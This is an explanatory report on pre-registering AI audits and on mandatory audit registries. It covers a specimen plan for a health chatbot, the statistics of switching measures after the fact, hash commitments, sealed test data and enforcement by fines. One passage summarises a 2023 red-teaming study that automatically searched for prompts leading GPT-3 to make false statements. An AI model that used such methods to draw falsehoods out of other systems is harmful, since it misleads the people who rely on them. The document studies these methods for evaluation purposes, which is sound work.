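The most detailed guide to registering tests of AI systems is *PREP-Eval* (2026), by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. It has six phases:

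1. The evaluators decide what the evaluation is for and what would make it a success.
2. They choose the tests and decide how to analyse the results.
3. They write a project plan and, at step 3.2, register it in a time-stamped repository.
4. They collect the data, after a small pilot if they want one.
5. They carry out the planned analysis and any additional ones.
6. They draw conclusions and, at step 6.4, file a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

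The registrations at steps 3.2 and 6.4 are the minimum. Evaluators may revise the design later, but the original plan stays on file. The registration can be public or private, and evaluators can leave out sensitive details. A private registration is useful to readers outside the company only if someone eventually publishes it.

Carro and colleagues think the protocol is most useful when others will treat the results as evidence, as they do with audits. They advise against it for very quick evaluations, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. It is also less suited to studies of how AI changes people's performance, such as tests of whether a chatbot helps novices carry out a laboratory task.

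Other recommendations for registration are less detailed. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to register their protocols and to define the measures and criteria themselves, so that they don't merely check the company's own choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration, according to a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Carro and colleagues, who cite the institute's statement, note that earlier recommendations gave few details of how to pre-register.

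### A specimen plan

Suppose a company says that its health chatbot recognises medical emergencies, and hires an auditor to check. The auditor might register this plan on 1 March 2027:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Version 4.2, with the same instructions, settings and safeguards that the public gets. Each case starts a new conversation. |
| Claim tested | When an adult describes a medical emergency, the chatbot fails to advise emergency help less than 5% of the time. |
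| Data source | Cases drawn at random from 5,000 that emergency doctors wrote for the auditor. The company has seen none of them. |
| Main measure | The number of misses, meaning cases in which the first reply doesn't tell the user to get emergency help. Two doctors judge each reply and a third settles disagreements. A blank reply is a miss. |
| Pass rule | 16 misses or fewer |
| Sample size | 500 cases |
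| Attempts allowed | One |
| Stopping rule | Test all 500 cases, whatever the early results. |
| Deviations procedure | Record each change in a dated log before looking at the results it affects, explain it in the report, and give the originally planned result too if possible. |
| Reporting date | 1 June 2027, whether the chatbot passes or fails |

The plan has to describe the system precisely because small changes in how a tester uses a model can change the result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models to judge whether people or AI had written 100 academic reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. With a basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly attributed none of the reviews to AI when given them one at a time, and 13 when given them in batches of ten. A company that could choose the format after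 seeing both results could report an error rate of either 0% or 13%.

Published results often omit these details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, combines public test results for 5,816 AI models. The researchers looked for two basic settings: the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, and the maximum length of its answers. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one of these items was missing from 96.5% of the results they examined.

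The plan has to set the pass rule and sample size together. The company claims a miss rate below 5%, and 5% of 500 emergencies is 25. If the limit were 25 misses, a chatbot that really misses 5% of emergencies would pass slightly more than half the time. With a limit of 16, it would pass less than 4% of the time, while a chatbot that misses 2% would still pass about 97% of the time. An auditor who could choose the limit after counting the misses could pass almost any chatbot.

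Extra attempts weaken the pass rule. If the company could have three attempts, each with fresh cases, the chatbot that misses 5% would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once. The auditor could reduce that chance to about 3% by lowering the limit to 14 misses. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to check claims that AI research agents have made discoveries. It sets a total error budget in advance, and starting an audit uses up part of that budget, even if nobody finishes the audit. Under this rule, a company can't keep an attempt from counting by abandoning an audit that is going badly.

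Without a stopping rule, an auditor could stop when the results happen to look good. Suppose the auditor checked the results after 100 cases and declared a pass if the chatbot had missed three or fewer, roughly the same proportion as 16 in 500. The chatbot that misses 5% would pass about 26% of the time. Some trials allow early looks at the data, but their planners compensate by setting stricter limits for those looks.

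The deviations procedure lets the auditor correct mistakes without hiding them. For example, if 20 of the cases turn out not to describe emergencies, the auditor can remove them, but should report the result with and without them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of AI models and financial markets, used a dated log for changes to its plan. The researchers wrote the plan on 24 October 2026 and amended it three times that day, before they had any data or model output. They recorded later changes in the log, where they could add new entries but not rewrite old ones.

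### Why the main measure has to be fixed

Suppose the auditor could also measure how often the chatbot recommends a wrong dose, overlooks a dangerous drug combination, invents a medical source or reveals a patient's details. An unsound chatbot has a 5% chance of passing each of these five measures, independently of the others. Its chance of failing all five is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so its chance of passing at least one is 23%. With 20 measures, that chance rises to 64%.

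The arithmetic is the same as for a vendor that buys several audits. With *m* independent measures and a chance *b* of passing each, the result is:

1 − (1 − *b*)^*m*

If the auditor can choose the main measure after seeing the results, a company whose system should almost always fail has a 23% chance of a favourable headline with five measures. Naming the main measure in advance keeps that chance at 5%, however many others appear in the report.

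These figures, like those for independent audits, are probably too high because measures of the same system usually overlap. But companies can also choose among subgroups, time periods and ways of scoring the same answers, and a reader won't know how many of these the auditor tried.

Some audits need more than one main measure because a system that passes a test on emergencies but recommends lethal doses isn't safe. The auditor can then require the system to pass every measure, which makes a lucky pass less likely. If passing one of five measures is enough, each needs a stricter limit. Reducing the unsound chatbot's chance of passing each measure from 5% to 1% would keep its chance of passing the audit just below 5%, but sound systems would also fail more often unless the auditor tested more cases.

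The auditor can still look for problems beyond the main measure set in the plan. A test of a claim set in advance is called confirmatory, and a search for something unexpected is called exploratory. Suppose the chatbot passes with 15 misses, but the auditor notices that six of them involve strokes in people under 40. This may be a serious flaw, or a chance pattern of the kind that appears when someone checks enough subgroups. The auditor should report it as exploratory, then register a second test with new cases of strokes in young people.

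Registration matters more for reassuring findings than for alarming ones. If a tester gets a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose, the failure is real even if nobody planned to look for it. But testers need a plan to estimate how often the failure happens, or to support the conclusion that it is rare.

The second test needs new cases because the old ones suggested the idea. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of AI models that learn how fluids move, applied a strict version of this rule. The researchers sealed their test data and opened each set only once, using a program they had fixed beforehand. They then retired the set so they couldn't adjust their methods and test on the same data again.

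### Registering a plan without revealing the test

A company that knew the 500 emergencies in advance could train its chatbot to handle only those. An auditor may also want to keep a plan private for security reasons, for example if it describes how to get a model to help with a cyberattack. There are three ways to register such a plan before the test without revealing it.

In a sealed deposit, the auditor gives the plan to an outside party, which records the date and keeps the contents private. The Open Science Framework, a public repository for research, already lets researchers register plans and keep them hidden. But an auditor or company that decides when to unseal the plan can leave it sealed after a bad result.

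Delayed release avoids this by fixing the publication date in advance. The outside party would publish the specimen plan on 1 June even if the auditor had produced no report. The auditor can also publish most of the plan immediately and seal only the test cases. Readers would then know from the start which system and measure the auditor had chosen, but the company would still not know the questions.

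An auditor can keep the plan private until after the test by first publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits, and changing even a comma produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to create a second file with the same code. After the test, the auditor publishes the plan, and any reader can run the same program on it to check that the codes match. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes its codes and instructions for this check.

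A short plan needs extra protection because the company may be able to guess it. If the company knows everything in the plan except which of 20 tests the auditor chose, it can write out all 20 versions, calculate their codes and see which one matches the auditor's. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random string, called a salt, to the plan before calculating the code, and reveals the salt with the plan. *SlowLab* (2026), a test of how AI agents plan long experiments, used salted hashes for the random numbers that determined its test sites.

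Even if the plan is secret, the company can record the test questions and use them to train the next version if the auditor sends them to the chatbot through the company's ordinary service. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prevent this. They put a Google model and an outside organisation's private safety questions into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. Each side could check which software was running before sending anything in. The evaluator received overall scores but didn't see the model's internal workings, and Google didn't see the questions.

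The method depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not working together to break the encryption. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google break the encryption.

### What a hash proves

A matching hash proves that the plan hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. It proves when the plan existed only if there is reliable evidence of when the hash was published. A date in the company's own files is weak evidence because the company could alter it. For example, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a language model for longevity research, gives a hash of its plan and the time, to the second, when the researchers finalized it. But the plan and the record of that time are both in a repository that wasn't public when the paper appeared, so readers couldn't check either.

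PRML, a free tool that one developer is promoting through the Manifund appeal, timestamps audit plans. Before a test, the user fills in nine fields, including the measure, pass mark and dataset. The tool then hashes the entries and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. Anyone can later check whether the plan has changed and whether the result met the pass mark. The developer claims only that this proves the user set the pass mark before the test, not that the result is correct.

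A hash also doesn't show whether the auditor followed the plan. PRML doesn't yet have a standard way to connect a plan to records of the test, and its developer is seeking $13,000 to add one. The hash also has to cover the right files. The *SlowLab* researchers set their test to start only if 167 files matched the registered versions, but those files didn't include the documents that set out the plan. The researchers disclosed the omission and later recorded those documents' hashes from a copy they had stored online before the test.

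A hash also can't show how many other plans were sealed. Suppose a company writes 20 plans for the same audit, each naming a different main measure, and publishes all 20 hashes without saying what they are for. After the test, it reveals a plan whose measure the system passed. The plan, its hash and its date are all genuine, but an unsound system would have a 64% chance of passing on at least one of the 20 measures.

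Linking the codes together is only a partial safeguard. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes an automated research system for finance that records every trial in a ledger. Each record contains the previous record's hash, so removing a failed trial would break the chain. A company could still keep two ledgers and show only the better one. To detect this, Ning and colleagues would have an independent authority anchor the ledgers and would also use the AI provider's records, which could reveal tests that someone started and left out. An outside party could also publish the number of plans it holds for each system, as a mandatory registry might.

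### Red-teaming, new versions and trial runs

Carro and colleagues argue that auditors can register a plan and still explore, because the plan only shows which decisions came first. They are replying to the objection that nobody can script open-ended red-teaming. Good attackers change their approach as they learn, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their methods and scope as problems emerge.

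An auditor can register the conditions of red-teaming without choosing the attacks in advance. The plan could specify ten testers with certain skills, 400 hours of work, the testers' access to the system, and what counts as a successful attack. It could also commit the auditor to reporting every success. If the testers find nothing, readers will know how hard they tried and that the company didn't replace a stronger team with a weaker one after the first week.

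Carro and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study in which researchers built a program to find prompts that would lead the language model GPT-3 to make false statements. In Carro and colleagues' reconstruction, the researchers aimed to raise the rate of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%. The rate was 74% on a sample of 100 prompts. Many of the prompts were about American politicians and Russia, although nobody had told the program to choose that subject. The researchers could therefore have registered their target without knowing which attacks would work.

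The same study shows why a plan should specify who or what will judge the results. When the researchers used ChatGPT's labels instead of people's, the program appeared to do slightly better, at 76%, but the statements it produced were often toxic or nonsensical and had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Researchers who can choose the judge afterwards could report the higher figure. This study had no registered plan, so it only illustrates how one might work.

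Another objection is that models change too quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to use the same model version throughout a study, because an update partway through can make the results hard to interpret.

Rapid changes to AI systems affect any audit, with or without a registered plan, but a plan at least makes clear which version the result applies to. It can also include a rule for updates, such as requiring the company to keep version 4.2 available until the test ends, or requiring the auditor to report the audit as incomplete and start again. The auditor can reuse a good plan by registering it again for each new version, with fresh cases. The first plan will still take work, but the auditor would have to do much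 of that work later anyway, and planning can prevent expensive mistakes such as collecting too few cases.

The most serious objection to pre-registration is that a company can test its system privately, see that it passes, and only then ask the auditor to register the plan. Patients' results in a medical trial don't exist until the trial takes place, but an AI company can run its own model thousands of times before anyone registers anything.

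Carro and colleagues propose public registration followed by outside review. If a reviewer can demand changes to the plan, a company's existing results may no longer fit it. Large changes will discourage cheating, but a request for 600 cases instead of 500 won't deter a company that already knows its chatbot does well on emergencies.

It is probably more effective to keep the test cases from the company and draw them at random after registration. The company then can't check in advance whether the chatbot will pass the test. It can still practise on similar cases, and if this makes the chatbot better at recognising emergencies in general, the public benefits. The auditor should also choose the measure, because the company could pick one on which it already knew the chatbot did well.

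Private trial runs can be useful because they reveal broken software and unclear instructions, but hiding them is dangerous. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a study of AI models, required any pilot results that had influenced its design to be reported alongside the main results. An audit plan could include the same rule and a request that the company list its own earlier tests of the claim, although an auditor would have trouble verifying that the list was complete.

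### Registering before the model exists

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to rule out trial runs altogether. They focus on researchers who use language models as measuring tools, for example to judge from people's food diaries whether a diet is working. A researcher can try prompts until one produces the desired answer, and then register that prompt as the plan.

Under this proposal, the researcher develops the method on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models will qualify. The final test uses the first qualifying model released afterwards, so the researcher can't have already tried the method on it. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another.

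Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. One used the human-written reviews, and the other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, with no diet in between. They tested 20 models with 11 methods, each a combination of prompts and settings. On the reviews, 23 pairings of model and method gave a false effect that could be checked against a later model, and 17 of these effects (73.9%) disappeared on the next model. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7%) disappeared.

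Some of these false effects were probably due to luck. The researchers counted an effect in the diaries if, in at least 53% of cases, the model's answer was that people had eaten less on the second day. Random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and wouldn't be expected to reach it again. But the proposal also worked well at most of the higher thresholds the researchers tried. It didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect.

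The researchers registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven methods had produced false effects on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not do so on Grok. The researchers disclosed that GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before they registered and wasn't in their original list of models. Their published figures show that this deviation made the result look slightly worse, because five methods had produced false effects on GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model released before GPT 5.4, and none of those did so on Grok.

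A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next qualifying model. This is a short delay for a research study, but an audit usually covers one particular system. An employer that wants to know whether version 4.2 is safe can't use the result for a different company's model.

An auditor could adapt the idea by registering a plan for the next version of a company's model before the company has built it. Neither side could then know whether that version would pass. But unlike the researchers, the company controls the model. It could train the new version to do well on the registered measure, delay the release, or give the version a name that the plan doesn't cover. The auditor would therefore need to keep the test cases secret and define "next version" carefully.

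### How many auditors register plans?

There is little sign that registration is common in AI testing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

This finding shows that a reader who starts from these public records won't find a plan to compare with the results, but someone may still have registered one. The researchers mostly gathered information automatically from existing public sources, which may not have linked to a registered plan, and they deliberately left decisions made before a test for other systems to record. Many entries also had little information of any kind, with the typical benchmark filling only 10.7% of the fields. An auditor might also use an unregistered benchmark as part of a registered audit.

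AI research has no strong tradition of pre-registration. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that the field's conferences and journals don't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. Of the six examples in *PREP-Eval*, five apply the protocol to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so they add no new pre-registered studies.

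More researchers may be starting to register their tests. Several of the studies described here that had hashed or time-stamped plans appeared between July and November 2026. But these researchers were testing their own ideas, and most had less to lose from a bad result than a company whose product is being audited.

Even the pass rule is often missing from published assessments. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies have outsiders test their AI applications, asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 and found only three with enough information to work out the rule for passing. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but published the method and a record for each document so that others could check the count.

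One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Some AI audits may therefore follow a plan that only the auditor and client can see. Such a plan protects the client from an auditor who changes the criteria, but it doesn't help outsiders tell whether the auditor and client changed them together.

PRML had almost no users in August 2026. Its developer has promised to stop developing it unless, by 1 February 2027, somebody requires it before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses it, or builds it into a larger testing tool. Originally, the deadline was 1 December 2026 and the test was whether another tool would adopt it. The developer changed both, and a dated correction in the funding appeal gives the old terms and the reason.

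## What would a mandatory audit registry record, and who would enforce it?

Hardly anyone registers plans for AI audits voluntarily, and a company that expects a bad result has little reason to start. A mandatory audit registry would require an entry for every audit from the day it begins. There are many proposals for AI "registries", and a few are law, but most of them list AI systems, AI models or auditing firms rather than audits.

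### Lists of systems, models and auditors

A list of AI systems tells people where organisations use AI. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of auditors' access to data, notes that the EU's AI Act creates one for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The supplier must enter the system's name, purpose and status, along with any certificate from an outside assessor, but the list has no field for an assessment that the system failed. The duty to register was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, along with other rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027.

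Members of the US Congress have introduced several versions of an Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, but Congress passed none of those introduced up to 2025. The later versions would require large companies to assess the software they use for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission would publish part of this information in a public repository. The companies would assess their own software and report afterwards, so an outside audit that went badly could stay out of the repository.

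*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of the most capable AI models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. Each entry would cover the model's size, training data and security, and the results of any tests the developer had run. This would put some internal tests on record, but the government could keep entries confidential, and a model that tested badly and was never released wouldn't need an entry. No government has adopted the full proposal. Illinois will start a simpler list of developers on 1 January 2027.

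California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open an online register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will see each auditor's registration number, contact details, accreditations and procedures, and the California laws under which it works. But the auditor gives its report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to list the audits themselves, so a job applicant rejected by software won't be able to use the register to check whether the software failed an audit.

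The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the law and a companion law on organisations that verify AI systems, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Proposals to list audits

NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) comes closest to proposing an official audit registry in the US. It recommends that the federal government strengthen its ability to deal with AI risks that cut across industries, and gives a "national registry of disclosable AI system audits" as one example of what this could produce. NTIA lists this separately from a registry of high-risk AI deployments. The word "disclosable" seems to exclude audits that a company may lawfully keep secret. NTIA doesn't specify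 whether an entry would open at the start of an audit or after the report. The federal government hasn't created the registry.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could eventually run a "live AI assurance tracker", a public website showing each company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and its recent audit conclusions. Readers might notice if a company changed its auditor. But the paper's one-sentence description of the tracker doesn't mention audits that end without a conclusion.

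*Accelerate AI Trust*, a commentary by Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues, proposes a more specialised registry for AI tools that help run clinical trials, for example by finding suitable patients. It would record how well these tools work, including their failures, but it would be voluntary. The commentary gives reason to doubt that a voluntary registry would work, since it credits legal mandates with getting commercially inconvenient trial results in medicine on the record. It also says that companies may fear regulators will mistake an admitted AI failure for a breach of the rules.

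| What the registry lists | Example | Status | Must an audit appear when it begins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | EU database | Law, but the Commission proposed a delay | No |
| AI systems | Algorithmic Accountability repository | Bills that Congress hasn't passed | No |
| AI models | McKernon and colleagues | Proposal | No |
| Auditors | California's AB 1405 | Law; opens by January 2029 | No |
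| Audits | NTIA | Recommended in 2024, not created | Not specified |
| Audit conclusions | Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Not specified |
| Results of using AI in clinical trials | Vulcano and colleagues | Proposal, voluntary | No |

The last column matters most for selective disclosure, since an entry that opens only with the report can't reveal a buried audit.

### A specimen entry

Take the health chatbot from the specimen audit plan. Its auditor planned to test it on 500 emergencies and pass it if it missed no more than 16. On 1 March 2027, before the first test, the registry entry might look like this:

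| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AUD-2027-0415 | Connects the entry to the report and to any advertisement that cites it |
| Auditee | Legal name of the company and its parent | Brings together audits bought by different subsidiaries |
| Auditor | Name and registration number | Shows when a company changes auditors |
| System version | Version 4.2, with every name it is sold under | Shows which product the result applies to |
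| Plan | Filed 1 March 2027, with the test cases sealed | Lets readers check for outcome switching |
| Start date | 1 March 2027 | Proves that the entry came before the tests |
| Due date | 1 June 2027 | Shows when silence becomes suspicious |
| Status | Under way | Separates unfinished audits from missing results |
| Result | None yet | Will give the number of misses and a link to the report |
| Reason for ending early | Blank | Helps readers interpret an audit that stopped |

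The registry should keep every earlier version of an entry, as ClinicalTrials.gov does, and mark any withheld fields. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) compares existing German registers of AI systems with a published design for a national one. It marks the design's requirements that outsiders couldn't check as "No Access" instead of dropping them, so readers can see the limits of the assessment. The plan for an audit of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks might need to stay secret, but the registry entry could still give the company, the auditor and the dates.

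### An abandoned audit and an overdue one

Suppose the company cancels the audit on 10 April, when the auditor has tested 300 cases and found 14 misses. The auditor changes the status to "ended early" and enters these partial results. The company and the auditor each give a reason. The company writes that it is about to replace version 4.2. The auditor writes that the company cancelled two days after asking for the running total.

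The partial results let readers judge the explanation. The chatbot could have missed only two of the remaining 200 emergencies and still passed. If it had kept missing them at the same rate, its chance of passing would have been less than 1%. Without the partial results, the entry would show only that a company had stopped testing an outdated product, which is common.

Withdrawing a product shouldn't end the duty to report on it, because people may want to know what it did while it was in use. *Access Denied* describes how the UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never shared any more information about it.

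Suppose the auditor finishes the tests, but no report arrives by the 1 June deadline. The registry's software automatically changes the status to "overdue" the next day. Nobody has to complain first, as they usually do in New York. If the report arrives on 20 August, the entry will show that it was 80 days late. The company can ask for more time, perhaps because the auditor is ill, but the original due date stays visible beside the new one so that the company can't keep an unwelcome audit "under way" forever by moving the date.

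### Which tests need an entry?

Sponsors of US drug trials have 21 days after enrolling the first participant to register. The same deadline would be too late for many AI audits, since an auditor could put 500 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon. The registry would therefore have to require an entry before the first test.

Registration could be due when the company signs a contract, the auditor gets access to non-public information or the auditor runs a first test, whichever comes first. If only a contract triggered registration, a company could ask several auditors for an informal opinion and hire the one that sounded most favourable. US bond issuers can do something similar with preliminary ratings.

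Rehearsal audits are a harder case. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI developers consider a trial audit before the state's annual audits become compulsory in 2028, so that they can find and fix problems. This is sensible advice, because the public benefits if a company fixes a dangerous model. But if companies don't have to register rehearsals, they can call each audit a rehearsal until one goes well. A registry could list each rehearsal and its date while keeping the details private, so that readers who saw a pass would at least know how many attempts came before it.

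The registry probably shouldn't include ordinary internal tests. A developer may run thousands of these on unfinished models, which would make its real audits hard to find, and they lack an outside auditor's conclusion. Leaving them out lets a company practise for an audit in private, but the audit's entry could include the company's own list of earlier tests of the claim. A false list would need a penalty. Illinois already bans materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk, but a list of tests for hiring bias would need a different law.

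A company might also have its lawyers commission an audit so that legal privilege keeps the findings confidential. To prevent this, the law could require whoever does the testing to register the audit, regardless of who hired them. Legislators would have to decide whether privilege protects only the findings or also the fact that the audit took place.

### Renaming and splitting an audit

If companies must register only work called an "audit", they will buy "readiness reviews" and "gap analyses" instead. A definition based on the work itself would be harder to avoid. It would cover any assessment in which an outsider, with the company's money or cooperation, tests a system against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. California's definition covers audits of controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law", so an audit of a voluntary claim, such as the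 chatbot's ability to recognise emergencies, would probably fall outside it.

A company could also split one audit with five measures into five audits with one measure each, then advertise whichever the system passed. An unsound system would then have several chances to pass by luck. The registry would list the failures too, but a customer given a link to the successful audit might never look for them. Each entry should therefore begin with a count of all the audits of that system, such as "five audits, one pass, four failures".

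This count is useful only if the registry can identify audits of the same system. A company could hide the connection by spreading audits among subsidiaries, or by changing the version number from 4.2 to 4.3 after a failure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a statement of every name under which they do business, and privately held ones must also list anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. With similar information, an audit registry could group entries by owner, keep successive versions of a product on one page, and ask the company what had changed between them. Someone would still have to decide when a heavily revised product counts as a new one.

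### A registry of audits that already works

The US Federal Audit Clearinghouse is a public website for audits of organisations that spend federal grants. States, cities, universities and charities need an audit if they spend at least $1 million of federal money in a financial year. The threshold was $750,000 for years that began before October 2024. The auditor checks the organisation's accounts and whether it met its grant conditions.

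The organisation must file the audit within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report or within nine months of the end of its financial year, whichever comes first. If a charity's financial year ends on 31 December 2026 and the report arrives on 1 June 2027, the charity has until 1 July to file it. If the auditor or the charity delays the report, the deadline is still 30 September.

Illinois applies the 30-day rule to its annual AI audits but has no equivalent of the September deadline, so a developer that dislikes the draft gains time if the final report is late. The audit provisions also don't require the developer to announce when an audit begins. If a developer dismissed one auditor in April and hired another in May, the public might see only the second auditor's report.

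Anyone can search the Clearinghouse and download reports, which include the auditor's findings and the organisation's plan for correcting any problems. Native American tribes can choose to keep their reports off the public site. A submission is complete only when both the organisation and its auditor have certified it.

The Clearinghouse works partly because federal agencies know who received their grants, so they can tell which organisations may owe an audit. New York, by contrast, has no list of employers that use hiring software. Federal agencies can also withhold payments from an organisation that refuses to be audited, or end its grant. But the Clearinghouse doesn't open an entry when an audit begins, so it has the same gap as Illinois if an organisation replaces its auditor partway through.

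### What could make companies file?

AI companies often need neither a regulator's approval nor a journal's acceptance, so an audit registry would have to get its force from elsewhere.

Governments could refuse to buy AI systems with overdue audits. NTIA recommends requiring federal suppliers to follow sound assurance practices, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to be a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence. California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). With an audit registry, an official could check whether a product's audit is overdue just by looking it up. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, some frontier developers don't sell to governments.

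McKernon and colleagues would also require other customers to use only registered models. A similar rule for audits would stop a hospital from using a chatbot whose audit was overdue. Such a rule could be very effective, because a company with one overdue audit might lose most of its customers at once. It would also be hard on the hospital, which might depend on the software and have no control over the audit.

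A state can also control access to its market. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, renewed every year. The legislature could require that statement to list every audit begun since the last one, and could block renewal while a result was overdue. However, a company might doubt that the state would shut down a service used by millions over one late report.

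Insurers have their own reasons to want audit results. Brundage and colleagues report that some are starting to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others offer special cover for it. An insurer could charge a company more if its audit were overdue. But it could also ask to see every audit in confidence, which would protect the insurer without informing the public.

Placing the duty on the auditor may be the most promising approach, because a company can't hide an outside audit without the auditor's cooperation. The auditor may worry about losing a client, but it doesn't lose sales when the client's product fails. Under California's law, the state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. From 2029, a removed auditor could no longer perform covered audits in the state. If legislators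 added a duty to file an entry for each audit, an auditor that hid one client's failure would risk losing covered audits for its many other clients there.

California's law would also help the state find unregistered audits. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an inspector could compare these with the registry. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations. Accountancy firms are partly exempt, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

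Someone would have to run and pay for the registry. Vulcano and colleagues say the keeper of their clinical registry should have standing with all the organisations involved, transparent governance and no commercial stake in the results. A public agency could meet these conditions, though it might also buy or use some of the audited systems. The agency that will run California's register of auditors estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors' fees are meant to cover this. Illinois can divide its costs among the large developers.

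### How large would a fine have to be?

Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois can fine a large frontier developer for violations such as failing to publish a required document, up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Whether such a fine would work depends on what a company expects to lose by publishing.

Suppose a developer has sales of $1 billion a year and expects a failed audit to cost it 1% of them, or $10 million. If it hides the result, there is some chance that the state will find out, impose a fine and publish the result anyway. Let *L* be the loss from publication, *F* the fine and *d* the chance of being caught. Publishing costs *L*, while hiding costs *d*(*F* + *L*) on average. Publishing is cheaper only if:

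*F* > *L*(1 − *d*)/*d*

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed to make publishing cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $90 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million |
| 77% | About $3 million |
| 91% | About $1 million |

A $1 million fine can be enough to deter a company, but only if the company is almost certain to be caught. A registry makes overdue results much easier to catch, since anyone can see that they are late, but it helps much less with an audit that was never registered. The penalty for running an unregistered audit should therefore be far higher than the penalty for reporting late.

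The calculation assumes that the state can obtain the result and publish it. If the state can only impose a fine, a company that hides the result pays *dF* on average, and the fine would have to exceed $10 million even if the company were certain to be caught. The Illinois maximum for a single violation would be too low, and the company could pay it and keep the result secret. A power to publish the missing report could therefore matter more than a larger fine.

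Larger companies also have more to lose from a bad result. If the same 1% applied to a developer with sales of $20 billion, it would lose $200 million. A $1 million fine would then deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 99.5%. McKernon and colleagues would avoid this problem by setting fines for unregistered models as a percentage of turnover. Delay also matters, because a result published a year late may concern a version the company no longer sells, and would then cost it little.

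No fine works if the regulator doesn't use it, as with missing trial results in the US.

### Does registration suit AI?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that registering AI models and the people or companies responsible for them is well suited to the risks of AI. One objection is that the criteria may not track risk. The Illinois law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but Guha and colleagues note that much smaller systems can predict new toxic chemicals.

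An audit registry partly avoids this objection because the duty to register begins when an audit starts, so nobody has to estimate how dangerous the system is. But if a risky system falls below the threshold for compulsory audits and its owner never orders one, the system won't appear in the registry.

Guha and colleagues also warn of too many entries, evasion and poor coordination between agencies. The number of entries should be manageable if the registry excludes internal tests. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse receives tens of thousands of audits a year, while researchers looking for New York's hiring audits found 116 in about 16 months. Evasion may be a greater problem for audits than for models because the public can usually see that a company has released a model but not that it has hired an auditor. This is another reason to make auditors responsible for filing.

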